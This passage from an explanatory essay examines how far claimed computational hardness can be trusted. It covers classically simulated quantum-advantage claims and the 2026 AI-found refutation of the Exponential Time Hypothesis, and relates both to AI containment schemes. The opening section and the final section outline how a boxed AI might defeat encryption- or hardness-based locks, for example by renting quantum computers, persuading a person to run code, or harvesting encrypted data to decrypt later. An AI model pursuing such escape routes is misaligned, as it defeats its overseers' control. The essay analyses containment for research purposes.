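All these gaps favor quantum computers. A quantum computer can provably do anything a classical computer can do with at most a modest slowdown, so BQP contains BPP. A problem that is hard for classical computers but easy for quantum ones can therefore restrict an AI only while the AI has no quantum computer. Once it gets one, it gains the speedups that these theorems and conjectures describe.

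Whether an AI can use a quantum computer depends on its circumstances. IBM has let the public run programs on its quantum computers over the internet since 2016, and other companies rent out theirs. An AI with money and a network connection could use one without building it, and an AI with neither might persuade a person to run the program. Early machines were far too small and unreliable to factor the numbers used in encryption, but better hardware would change that without any advance in mathematics. An AI could also copy encrypted data now and decrypt it when a suitable machine becomes available.

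A proof that quantum computers are stronger than classical ones wouldn't make Christiano's box any safer, because its encryption has to withstand both. Such a proof would help with Sevilla and Moreno's adversarial blinding, since the overseer would know that some tasks are infeasible for classical computers. But the overseer would still have to keep the AI from using any quantum computer, including the overseer's own.

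## How often have claimed quantum advantages been simulated classically?

An experiment demonstrates quantum advantage if a quantum device does a task that no available classical computer can do in reasonable time. Such a claim resembles a hardness-based guarantee because it is partly about what classical computers cannot do, but it is much easier to test. Other researchers can try the same task on classical computers, which physicists call classical simulation, and since 2019 they have often succeeded. Their results show how far off experts can be when they estimate how much classical computation a task requires.

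*A brief history of quantum vs classical computational advantage* (LaRose, 2024) lists 11 claims of quantum advantage made between October 2019 and March 2024. It classes a claim as "challenged" if later work greatly speeds up the classical simulation or casts doubt on part of the experiment. A claim is "weakly refuted" if a new algorithm could probably simulate the experiment on a classical computer that could be built in the near future. It is "refuted" only if a classical computer has performed the same task faster than the quantum device.

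The claims involve three tasks. Random circuit sampling and boson sampling are versions of the sampling problem described earlier. The first uses a randomly chosen circuit, and the second uses light in a network of mirrors with many exits, called modes. In the third task, quantum simulation, the device imitates a physical system, here a magnet. The table below updates LaRose's list to late 2026, partly from the physicist Dominik Hangleiter's review *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026). USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China.

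| Date | Device | Task | Size | Claimed gap | Best later classical result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2019 | Google Sycamore | Random circuits | 53 qubits | 200 seconds against 10,000 years | Simulated in 86.4 seconds | Refuted |
| Dec 2020 | USTC Jiuzhang | Boson sampling | 100 modes | 10^14 times faster | Approximate algorithm | Weakly refuted |
| June 2021 | USTC Zuchongzhi | Random circuits | 56 qubits | 1.2 hours against 8 years | Estimate of a few days on thousands of GPUs | Weakly refuted |
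| June 2021 | USTC Jiuzhang 2.0 | Boson sampling | 144 modes | 10^24 times faster | Approximate algorithm | Weakly refuted |
| Sept 2021 | USTC Zuchongzhi | Random circuits | 60 qubits | 4.2 hours against 48,000 years | Lower estimates, no simulation | Challenged |
| June 2022 | Xanadu Borealis | Boson sampling | 216 modes | 36 microseconds against 9,000 years per sample | Approximate algorithm | Weakly refuted |
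| Apr 2023 | Google Sycamore (two claims) | Random circuits | 67 and 70 qubits | 47 years for 70 qubits | None at this size | Both unrefuted |
| Apr 2023 | USTC Jiuzhang 3.0 | Boson sampling | 144 modes | 1.27 microseconds against 600 years per sample | Approximate algorithm | Weakly refuted |
| June 2023 | IBM Kyiv | Magnet simulation | 127 qubits | No time given | Simulated within weeks | Refuted |
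| Mar 2024 | D-Wave Advantage2 | Magnet simulation | 567 qubits | Minutes against millions of years | Similar accuracy on smaller cases | Challenged |

Two labels differ from LaRose's. He lists the 56-qubit Zuchongzhi experiment as challenged, but Hangleiter considers it within reach of simulation, which fits LaRose's definition of a weak refutation. LaRose lists D-Wave's claim as unrefuted because the main challenges came after his review.

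Researchers disagree about the boson sampling rows. *Gaussian boson sampling* (2026) treats the claims for Borealis and the second, third and fourth Jiuzhang machines as still standing, since exact simulation becomes intractable above roughly 100 modes and 100 simultaneous detections. Hangleiter counts every boson sampling experiment except a very recent one as simulated. But the devices don't produce exact samples either, because they lose many photons, and the approximate algorithm exploits this loss. *Gaussian boson sampling* itself reports a classical simulation whose photon counts are closer to the exact solution than those of experiments with up to 1,152 modes. This favours Hangleiter's view, at least for machines up to that size.

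### Sycamore

Google's Sycamore processor ran a circuit with 20 layers of operations on 53 qubits and produced a million bit strings in 200 seconds. Researchers grade such strings by how likely a perfect device would be to produce them. On this cross-entropy score, which works like the one in the 12-qubit memory experiment, a perfect device gets about 1 and coin flips get about 0. Sycamore scored about 0.002, because each two-qubit operation failed about 0.6 percent of the time and the errors accumulated.

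Google estimated that Summit, then a leading supercomputer, would need 10,000 years to produce strings of the same quality. IBM, which had seen a draft leaked from a NASA server, disagreed two days before Google's paper came out. Google had assumed that the 2^53 amplitudes wouldn't fit in Summit's memory. IBM proposed storing them on Summit's hard disks, which would take about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, and estimated that the computation would take two and a half days. LaRose notes that nobody ran this computation in the next five years.

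The successful simulations used tensor networks. This method represents each operation in the circuit as a small table of numbers and multiplies the tables together. The order of the multiplications doesn't affect the result, but a bad order produces enormous intermediate tables, which greatly increase the computation required. In February 2020 one group found an order that would have cut the estimated time on Summit to 195 days. In March 2021 two researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences produced a million strings in five days, though the strings were correlated with one another. Later simulations took 15 hours and then 86.4 seconds. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) states that classical computers have now produced uncorrelated samples of higher quality than Sycamore's in less time than the experiment took.

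Noise made Sycamore easier to simulate classically. To match its score of 0.002, a classical computer can draw 2,000 of the million strings from the correct distribution and choose the other 998,000 uniformly at random. This takes about 500 times less computation than simulating a noiseless device.

### IBM's 127 qubits

In June 2023 IBM used 127 qubits to simulate a magnet made of 127 spins, tiny magnets that can point up or down. The circuit had up to 60 layers of two-qubit operations. IBM estimated average properties of the magnet, such as how strongly it was magnetized, rather than producing samples. It ran the circuit at several noise levels and extrapolated to zero noise. Two standard tensor-network methods had failed on the hardest circuits, so IBM presented the results as evidence that quantum computers were already useful.

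Other groups reproduced the results within about two weeks. One did so on a single laptop core, faster than the quantum computer. LaRose cites five papers that refute the claim.

The circuit was easier to simulate than it looked because each qubit was connected to at most three others, and the shortest loop of connections contained 12 qubits. The network around any one qubit is therefore almost a tree, which is a network without loops. In a method called belief propagation, each part of a network passes a summary of its state to its neighbours until the summaries stop changing. The answer is exact on a tree and can be very accurate on a network with only long loops. IBM had compared its machine with methods poorly suited to this layout, so their failure was weak evidence about what classical computers could do.

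### D-Wave's spin glass

D-Wave's claim first appeared in March 2024, and *Science* published it a year later. The company simulated spin glasses, magnets whose spins are linked at random, so no arrangement satisfies every link. Its device starts with each spin in a superposition of up and down, then strengthens the links over 7 to 40 nanoseconds. The researchers wanted to know how strongly the final directions of different spins were correlated.

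According to *Quantum Advantage* (2026), a review of tensor-network simulations, D-Wave estimated that matching its largest experiments with matrix product states, which are chain-shaped tensor networks, would take the Frontier supercomputer millions of years. The calculation would also need about 700 petabytes of storage and as much electricity as the world uses in a year.

Two challenges to D-Wave's claim came out in March 2025. In *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025) used belief propagation on tensor networks with the same shape as D-Wave's magnets. Their results were more accurate than the device's on two kinds of lattice and about as accurate on a third. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo used a different method to simulate diamond-shaped lattices of up to 128 spins, but only for the shortest experiments.

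D-Wave replied in April. In *Comment on*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2025) praised both papers but argued that they had reproduced only a small part of the original work.

- Neither paper attempted the biclique, a network in which spins in one group link to spins throughout the other group. Methods that rely on local connections can't handle it.
- The tensor-network group's three-dimensional simulations stopped at 54 qubits, while D-Wave had gone up to 567. D-Wave had never claimed that the two-dimensional cases were beyond classical computers.
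- The simulations gave correlations between pairs of spins, whereas D-Wave's challenge was to sample complete final states.
- D-Wave had since run the hardest of these three-dimensional lattices with 3,367 qubits.

King and colleagues also argued that the classical simulation would take too long for D-Wave's largest experiment. Computing one pair correlation on a 50-qubit lattice took 15.5 seconds of processor time. A standard test of the largest experiment uses correlations among groups of four spins, and 567 spins contain about 4.3 billion such groups. At 15.5 seconds each, that comes to more than 2,000 years for one spin glass, and the test averages over 300 of them. King and colleagues acknowledged that a faster method might exist, so this is another estimate for one particular algorithm.

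Classical methods have since covered more of D-Wave's experiments. In *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026), Roeland Wiersema of the Flatiron Institute, a co-author of D-Wave's original paper, approximated the quantum state with a formula whose parameters he updated as the links grew stronger. For runs of 7 and 20 nanoseconds, his errors were similar to the device's on all four kinds of network he tried, including bicliques, though he struggled with larger versions of one three-dimensional lattice. He could measure his errors only where trusted reference calculations existed. He also simulated a 72-spin biclique for which no other method of this type was known to work, and his results agreed closely with D-Wave's.

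In August 2026, Hernández reported in *No quantum advantage (yet) in the world of tensor networks* that classical computation was more accurate than D-Wave's annealer for some spin glasses. Nobody has classically simulated D-Wave's largest three-dimensional experiments, so "challenged" is still the right label for its claim of quantum advantage. But the range of problems for which the claim might hold is much smaller than it was in 2024.

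### Claims that still stand

The original Sycamore run is the only random-circuit experiment that Hangleiter knows to have been fully simulated. Google's 67- and 70-qubit experiments of 2023 and a later 83-qubit experiment by USTC cannot yet be simulated classically. In December 2024, Google announced that its Willow chip had completed a random-circuit task in less than five minutes, and estimated that a supercomputer would take 10^25 years to do the same.

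Experiments by the company Quantinuum are particularly hard to simulate for their size. Its computers store qubits in trapped ions and can connect any two of them, which makes it harder to find an order for the multiplications that needs little computation. Its 56-qubit machine had an error rate of about 0.15 percent per two-qubit operation, a quarter of Sycamore's, and a 98-qubit machine has since done better. Fidelity measures how close the device's state is to the ideal one, and in these experiments it is around 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. A simulator that mixes correct samples with random strings therefore has to get about one string in ten right instead of one in a thousand.

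In Google's Quantum Echoes experiment, announced in October 2025, the processor ran a circuit forwards, disturbed one qubit, ran the circuit backwards, and measured how far the disturbance had spread. The result is a number, not a set of samples, and another quantum computer could check it. Google estimated that its processor was 13,000 times faster than Frontier. *Tensor Networks with Belief Propagation Cannot Feasibly Simulate Google's Quantum Echoes Experiment* (2026) rules out the method that worked on IBM's 127 qubits and on many of D-Wave's lattices, but other methods might still work. Google's estimate for Sycamore was too high by a factor of billions, and a much smaller error would erase a 13,000-fold advantage.

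### Has anyone checked the answers?

Hangleiter asked colleagues informally whether quantum advantage had been achieved, and fewer than half seemed to think so. He thinks many of them dismissed the idea after the Sycamore simulation and didn't follow the later experiments. He argues that the random-circuit experiments have achieved quantum advantage, although the task they perform is nearly useless.

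A difficulty for his case is that the cross-entropy score can't be computed for the hardest circuits, because it requires the ideal probability of each string, which no classical computer can work out. The experimenters estimate the score instead, for example by extrapolating from smaller circuits or from simplified circuits of the same size. Quantinuum also ran its circuits backwards and measured how often the qubits returned to their starting state. Different estimates agree, and when better simulations made it possible to compute Sycamore's actual score, it matched Google's estimate within the margin of error.

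A good score also has to mean that the device prepared roughly the right quantum state. Theorists have found that the score is a good measure of fidelity if the error rate per qubit and layer, multiplied by the number of qubits, stays below a threshold. Above it, the score can remain high after the fidelity has collapsed. Sycamore was right at the threshold in 2019, and later experiments were below it. Hangleiter compares the status of these experiments to that of the first good tests of Bell's inequality in the 1980s, which convinced most physicists that quantum correlations were real, though it took decades to close the remaining loopholes.

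The main loophole is that classical programs called spoofers can get a respectable score without doing the task. They cut the circuit into pieces that are easy to simulate, which introduces errors. Each layer multiplies their scores by about e^-0.4 to e^-0.5, compared with e^-0.2 to e^-0.4 for the experiments. Over 20 layers, a decay rate of 0.3 per layer leaves a score of about 0.0025, while 0.45 leaves about 0.0001. The quantum devices are therefore still ahead, but it is only a conjecture that spoofers can't catch up.

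Hangleiter answers that a physicist can reasonably assume the device isn't trying to cheat. That's fair for an experiment, but not enough for someone who has to rule out cheating by an adversary. He thinks the strongest objection is that the best theoretical evidence for hardness concerns nearly perfect devices, while most of the experiments had fidelities of around 0.1 percent. His main reply is that people have tried hard and failed to find an efficient algorithm for the noisy version.

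### An experiment designed to be checkable

In July 2026, IBM tried to close the verification loophole with three experiments that had built-in checks, which it announced in *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation*. Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that the company had dared others to prove it wrong. IBM posts the circuits and results on its public Quantum Advantage Tracker so that people can try.

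The experiment with the University of Chicago mostly used Clifford gates, which a classical computer can simulate easily. Extra qubits detected errors, and the researchers discarded every run with a detected error. This let them measure the fidelity directly. To make the circuit hard to simulate, they either changed the final measurement or added T gates, which are not Clifford gates, where they would not disturb the error checks. The announced circuit had 70 main qubits and 468 T gates.

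That circuit arranged its qubits in a line, and other researchers soon calculated the exact probability of every string it had produced. IBM and Chicago then posted a 64-qubit ring with 314 T gates. An earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates also remained to be simulated. The experimenters had estimated that this would take up to 10^25 seconds, or about 3 × 10^17 years.

Qiu and colleagues sampled from both circuits on eight GPUs.

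| Circuit | Quantum time | Classical time | Quantum score | Classical score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 qubits, no T gates | 1,950 seconds | 1,265 seconds | 0.466 | 1.025 |
| 64 qubits, 314 T gates | 870 seconds | 864 seconds | 0.390 | 1.009 |

A classical computer could simulate the 70-qubit circuit because its qubits were so strongly entangled. Measuring a suitably chosen half of them gives 35 bits that are equivalent to fair coin flips. The computer can generate those bits at random and then calculate the state of the other half, which takes 2^35 amplitudes instead of 2^70 and fits in the memory of two GPUs. The high entanglement had also led to the enormous estimate of the computation required, because the method behind that estimate gets slower as entanglement grows.

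The checks made the 64-qubit circuit easier to simulate. T gates can go only where the checks would miss a certain type of error, and good checks leave few such places except near the end. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and late T gates add little to the computation needed for simulation. Within a week of the classical result, the experimenters posted a new version with 35 T gates in the first half. Qiu and colleagues can't simulate it, but its guaranteed fidelity is only 0.162, compared with 0.349 before. They found no general law that a checkable circuit must be easy to simulate, so a later design might be both checkable and hard to simulate.

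### Speedups that disappeared on paper

Simulating an experiment of one size doesn't show that the quantum computer's advantage stops growing with size. The known simulations of random circuits at a given fidelity still take exponential time, so larger or less noisy circuits can again be too hard to simulate. More seriously, classical algorithms have eliminated the exponential advantage of some proposed quantum algorithms.

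The best-known case is a quantum algorithm, described by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash in 2016, that recommends products from a huge table of customers' ratings. Its running time grows only with a power of the logarithm of the table's size, while every classical method known at the time took exponentially longer. Ewin Tang, an undergraduate supervised by Aaronson, tried to prove that no classical algorithm could match this growth rate, but in 2018 she found one that did.

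The quantum algorithm needs the ratings in a special data structure so that it can quickly prepare a state whose amplitudes are proportional to them. Tang saw that the same structure lets a classical computer pick entries at random with probability proportional to their squares, which is enough to estimate many quantities without reading the whole table. For example, the products of the entries in the lists (3, 4) and (1, 2) add up to 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11. To estimate this sum, the computer picks a position using the squares in the first list, 9 and 16. These total 25, so it picks the first position 36 percent of the time and the second 64 percent. Each time, it divides the second list's entry by the first list's entry and multiplies by 25. This gives 8.33 for the first position and 12.5 for the second, and their average, weighted by how often each is picked, is exactly 11. The number of picks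 needed depends on the desired accuracy and the sizes of the sums, not on how long the lists are.

Tang's algorithm and the quantum algorithm both rely on the assumption that people's tastes follow a fairly small number of patterns. Researchers soon used her approach to remove the exponential speedups of quantum algorithms for clustering, finding the main patterns in data, and solving certain systems of equations. The classical versions can still be much slower in practice because their running times are large polynomials in other quantities.

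Approximate optimization, which LaRose also covers, had a smaller reversal. In 2014 Edward Farhi and colleagues found a quantum algorithm for satisfying as many equations as possible when each variable appears in at most D of them. A random guess satisfies half. The quantum algorithm guaranteed an extra share of about 1/D^(3/4), while the best classical guarantee at the time was an extra 1/D. Within months, ten computer scientists found a classical algorithm that guaranteed about 1/√D. Ignoring constants, for D = 10,000 the extra share is 0.01 percent for the earlier classical algorithm, 0.1 percent for the quantum one and 1 percent for the newer classical one.

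More than 30 years after the discovery of Shor's factoring algorithm, no comparably fast classical algorithm is publicly known. But nobody has a complete list of proposed quantum speedups, so nobody can calculate what share of them classical algorithms have matched.

### The share of claims overturned

For experiments, the rate can be calculated from LaRose's list, to which the last column below adds seven later claims. Six still stand: Quantinuum's two, USTC's 83-qubit circuit and its fourth Jiuzhang machine, and Google's Willow and Quantum Echoes results. The seventh, IBM and Chicago's 70-qubit circuit without T gates, counts as refuted. The other two experiments that IBM announced in July 2026 are too recent to judge.

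| Standard | LaRose's labels, 2024 | Same 11 claims, late 2026 | With seven later claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 2 of 11 (18%) | 2 of 11 (18%) | 3 of 18 (17%) |
| At least weakly refuted | 6 of 11 (55%) | 7 of 11 (64%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| At least challenged | 8 of 11 (73%) | 9 of 11 (82%) | 10 of 18 (56%) |

The share of claims that have been overturned therefore ranges from about a sixth to about four fifths, depending mostly on what counts as overturning a claim. With only 11 claims, two refutations would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between 2 and 52 percent, even if the claims were independent. They aren't independent, because USTC made five of them and Google three, and a single algorithm accounts for all four weak refutations in boson sampling.

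The record may also make hardness claims look less reliable than they are. Noise makes a quantum device easier to simulate, since a classical computer only has to do as well as a machine that is usually wrong. It doesn't help a code-breaker, because a key with a few wrong bits is normally useless. Experimenters also work close to the limit of what classical computers can do, since their devices can't go far beyond it. Sycamore had 2^53 amplitudes, while a 128-bit cipher has 2^128 keys. Cryptographers can choose a longer key with little extra computation, but Google couldn't simply add the 75 qubits needed to match the cipher.

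Uneven effort biases the record the other way, toward undercounting the claims that can be simulated. Many groups worked on Sycamore because it was the first and most famous claim, and it still took about two years for anyone to simulate it convincingly. Some of the claims that still stand are newer than that, and others have attracted far less attention. A claim may therefore be unrefuted because many people have tried and failed to simulate it, or because hardly anyone has tried.

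### How far off were the estimates?

The errors in the runtime estimates are more informative than the share of claims overturned. Google estimated that simulating Sycamore's experiment classically would take 10,000 years. Within five years, the figure had fallen to 86.4 seconds, a factor of about 3.7 billion. Cryptographers would count that as a loss of 32 bits, since each bit doubles the work. Some of the reduction came from faster hardware, but most came from better algorithms. Qiu and colleagues write that the 10,000 years was the runtime of one particular algorithm and never a lower bound. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) likewise notes that better classical algorithms can change what an experiment means after the fact.

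The estimate for IBM and Chicago's 70-qubit circuit was even further off, falling from as much as 10^25 seconds to 1,265 seconds, a loss of about 73 bits. If a 128-bit cipher lost that much, an attacker would need only 2^55 steps, which a machine doing 10^18 steps a second would finish in under a twentieth of a second. A loss of this size is much less likely for AES, which cryptographers have attacked for more than 25 years, than for a circuit that few people had examined. But nobody could have told from the size of the original estimate that it would fall so far. It came from methods that treated the circuit's strong entanglement as an obstacle, even though the entanglement made the sampling easy.

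The estimates that failed fastest were for circuits with some regularity that a new method could use, such as IBM's sparse network of 127 qubits. Estimates for random circuits have held up better since researchers learned from simulating Sycamore. Google published its estimate of 47 years for 70 qubits in 2023, after several competing groups had worked on the same kind of problem for four years, and nobody has yet simulated that experiment.

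## What did the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis show about conjectured limits?

Google's estimate of 10,000 years for Sycamore applied to one classical algorithm, so a better algorithm could prove it wrong without contradicting anything theorists believed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a much stronger claim about the limits of every possible algorithm for a certain problem, and researchers derived hundreds of other results from it. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic proved that it was false.

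### The 3-SAT problem

A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause has three terms, each a variable or its negation, and at least one of the three must be true. Here is a formula with three variables and four clauses.

- x or y or z
- (not x) or y or z
- x or (not y) or z
- (not x) or (not y) or (not z)

There are eight ways to set x, y and z, and each clause rules out exactly one. The first rules out making all three false. Together, the clauses leave four settings that work, such as x and y true and z false. If the formula contained all eight possible clauses, no setting would work. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a given formula has a setting that satisfies every clause.

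Trying every setting of n variables takes up to 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for n = 100. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) describes a faster algorithm, published by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer in 1985, that takes about 1.618^n steps, or about 8 × 10^20 for n = 100. By August 2026 the record was about 1.307^n steps, or about 4 × 10^11 for n = 100, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. All three running times are exponential, since they can be written as 2^n, 2^(0.694n) and 2^(0.386n).

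### What the hypothesis claimed

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed ETH in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. Under ETH, researchers might keep lowering the number in front of n, as they had from 1 to 0.694 to 0.386, but never below c. ETH is stronger than P ≠ NP, because a 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^√n steps would refute ETH but would be too slow to show that P = NP.

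The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns k-SAT, in which a clause may contain up to k variables. Under SETH, the possible savings over trying every setting shrink toward zero as k grows. For example, if SETH is true, there is some k for which no algorithm can finish in 2^(0.99n) steps, where n is the number of variables. SETH implies ETH, so refuting ETH also refutes SETH.

Researchers valued these hypotheses because they gave more precise limits than P ≠ NP, which implies only that some problems take more than polynomial time. One example is Fortnow's problem of finding k mutual friends among n Facebook users. Checking every group of k takes about n^k steps. ETH implied that the exponent has to grow in proportion to k, so no method could be fundamentally better. SETH implied limits even for problems that computers already solve in polynomial time, such as edit distance, the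 smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one text into another. For two texts of n letters, the standard method takes about n^2 steps, and SETH implied that no method could do it in n^1.99.

Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). The evidence for the hypothesis was thin by comparison. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier about why he believed various conjectures. For P ≠ NP, people's failure to find a fast algorithm convinced him less than the argument that such an algorithm would make every problem in NP easy. He had no similar argument for ETH, only the failed attempts and his own opinion.

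Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions as strong as SETH, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon.

### The proofs

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced the refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own refutation the same day. Both companies' models had found their algorithms on 16 October. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), its model found the core algorithm with no human input, in 14 million tokens of output. Anthropic's algorithm also counts the settings that satisfy a formula, which is harder than deciding whether one exists.

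Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For any fixed clause length, it is a polynomial in the size of the formula multiplied by

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O means the exponent may include an unspecified constant factor. Apart from that constant, the exponent is n multiplied by log log n / √(log n), and this second factor shrinks towards zero as n grows. For any positive c, however small, the exponent eventually falls below cn, so the minimum that ETH claimed doesn't exist.

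Both companies also published versions of their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The running time in OpenAI's Lean proof has (log log n)^2 in place of log log n, which is slightly slower but still refutes ETH. Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so someone has to read it. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's formal statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result.

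Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. Kintali showed that for every ε above zero there is an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like 2^(εn), which is enough to refute ETH. Cook (2026) reports that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained, 18-page proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. They used ChatGPT extensively but say the main ideas behind their constructions are their own.

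These short proofs weaken the argument that a conjecture is likely to be true because attempts to refute it have failed. Specialists missed an elementary refutation of ETH for 27 years, though it fits in 18 pages. Their failure would be easy to excuse if the refutation had required an entirely new branch of mathematics. In their defence, Mazor and Pass already knew which answer was right, which makes a proof much easier to find.

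### When does the new algorithm become faster?

The published running time leaves out a constant. Suppose, for illustration, that the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2. With n = 2^16, log n is 16 and log log n is 4, so the exponent is n × 4 / √16 = n, and the algorithm takes as long as trying every setting.

| Variables (n) | log log n / √(log n) | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2^16 = 65,536 | 4 / 4 | 2^n |
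| 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 6 / 8 | 2^(0.75n) |
| 2^256, about 10^77 | 8 / 16 | 2^(0.5n) |
| 2^1024, about 10^308 | 10 / 32 | 2^(0.31n) |

Apart from trivial formulas with fewer than 16 variables, the exponent drops below n only when n exceeds 2^16, and it doesn't reach n/2 until n = 2^256. The algorithm beats the old record of 2^(0.386n) only on formulas with more than about 2^558 variables. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, or about 2^266, so nobody could write such a formula down.

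The slower bound in OpenAI's Lean proof has an extra factor of log log n, which moves the break-even point from 2^16 to 2^65536 when the constant is again set to 1.

The actual algorithm is worse than this arithmetic suggests. Szeider used the parameter choices in OpenAI's paper to calculate when the algorithm stops being an exhaustive search. The version that achieves the published bound tries every setting for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A simpler version in the main text does the same for any formula with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables. OpenAI's algorithm is therefore slower than the one from 1985 on every formula that fits in any computer's memory.

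Later improvements might lower these thresholds, but probably not to useful sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) analyses a recursive method in which each level squares the number of nodes in a network and reduces the exponent per bit by a constant factor. Starting from a thousand nodes, the next three reductions need a million, a trillion and 10^24 nodes. The analysis counts only the largest terms and concludes that no algorithm of this type can gain anything on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, whatever constants its designers choose, so a practical algorithm would need a different idea.

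### What remains hard

Fortnow points out that the results people derived from ETH and SETH can still be true even though both assumptions are false. For example, refuting SETH does not by itself produce an n^1.99 algorithm for edit distance. The proof that no such algorithm exists relied on SETH and no longer holds, but its conclusion may well be correct.

Some consequences of the hypothesis did turn out to be false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that can also be solved faster because they translate into 3-SAT without needing many more variables. One is Independent Set, which on Facebook would mean finding the largest group in which no two people are friends. Swapping friends and strangers turns this into finding the largest group of mutual friends, so neither problem requires 2^(cn) steps for n users.

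For many other NP problems, the translation uses too many variables. A natural translation of the travelling salesman problem, for example, has one variable for each combination of a city and a position in the tour, so 100 cities need at least 10,000 variables. The small saving in the exponent can't make up for that. Fortnow notes that the best algorithms for this problem still take roughly 2^n steps. Even a modest increase in variables can be too much. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* gives the example of problems whose solution must form a connected network. The natural translation multiplies the number of variables by about log n, while the new algorithm divides the exponent by only about √(log n).

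P versus NP also remains open, since the new algorithm takes far more than polynomial time. According to Fortnow, even subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent on n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and OpenAI's algorithm is far slower than that.

In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) recommend replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. Brunner and colleagues prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that, for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1-ε)) steps. Refuting it would require dividing the exponent by a fixed power of n, such as n^0.01, which eventually grows much faster than √(log n). They also show that the usual way of deriving lower bounds from ETH still works with SH, which preserves much of the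 literature in a weaker form. But the only new reason the refutation gives to believe SH is that the new algorithms don't contradict it.

### Three conjectures refuted and one proved

Gasarch reports that Anthropic also refuted the standard hardness conjectures about two everyday problems in the same autumn that ETH fell. The first, 3SUM, is to find three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero. The conjecture was that no algorithm could do this in n^(2-ε) steps for any fixed ε above zero, and Anthropic found one that takes n^1.9992. The second is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network of n points. The conjectured limit was n^3 steps, and Anthropic's algorithm takes n^2.9995 when the distances are whole numbers.

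These improvements are also tiny at realistic sizes. Ignoring constants, the new 3SUM algorithm saves less than 2 percent of the work on a list of a billion numbers. The list would need 2^1250 numbers for the algorithm to halve the work. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM conjecture with a limit of n^1.5, at least until AI finds a faster algorithm.

AI has also proved a conjecture about hardness. Computational Complexity reported that the results OpenAI released in early October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns systems of equations in clock arithmetic, each of which fixes the difference between two variables, such as y − x = 3. If some setting satisfies all the equations, it is easy to find, because one can choose any value for x, use the equation to work out y, and continue to the other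 variables in the same way. But if even 1 percent of the equations are wrong, using one of them can make all the later values wrong.

The conjecture, now a theorem, says that for systems of equations modulo a large enough number, it is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) to distinguish a system in which 99 percent of the equations can be true at once from one in which at most 1 percent can. The same is true for percentages as close to 100 and 0 as one likes.

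The Unique Games theorem has many consequences for approximate solutions. Suppose someone wants the smallest group of Facebook users such that every friendship includes at least one member of the group. A simple method repeatedly finds a friendship with neither friend in the group and adds both. The result is never more than twice as large as necessary, because any valid group must contain at least one person from each of these pairs. The theorem implies that guaranteeing a group at most 1.99 times the minimum size is NP-hard.

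Gasarch jokes that he is now "1-for-4" on his favourite hardness assumptions, but this record doesn't show that three quarters of such conjectures are false. Refuting ETH required finding one algorithm, whereas proving it would also have proved P ≠ NP. A true conjecture of this kind is therefore likely to stay open, while a false one can be refuted by a single algorithm. The Unique Games Conjecture was easier to confirm because a person or an AI could do so by finding a certain kind of reduction. Without further assumptions, its proof doesn't show that any problem is hard, because the clock equations would be easy too if P = NP.

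### What a guarantee would have lost

Christiano's box and the debate protocols don't assume ETH, and homomorphic encryption relies on separate assumptions about lattice problems. But suppose operators had locked up an AI using a 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables, so that it could escape only by finding values that satisfy every clause. They might have justified the lock with ETH, which said that any algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c > 0.

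The refutation would have left them without a justification. They couldn't keep the argument with a somewhat smaller number, because there is no longer any c to put into the formula. SH would give them another asymptotic claim, but still no number of steps for 1,000 variables.

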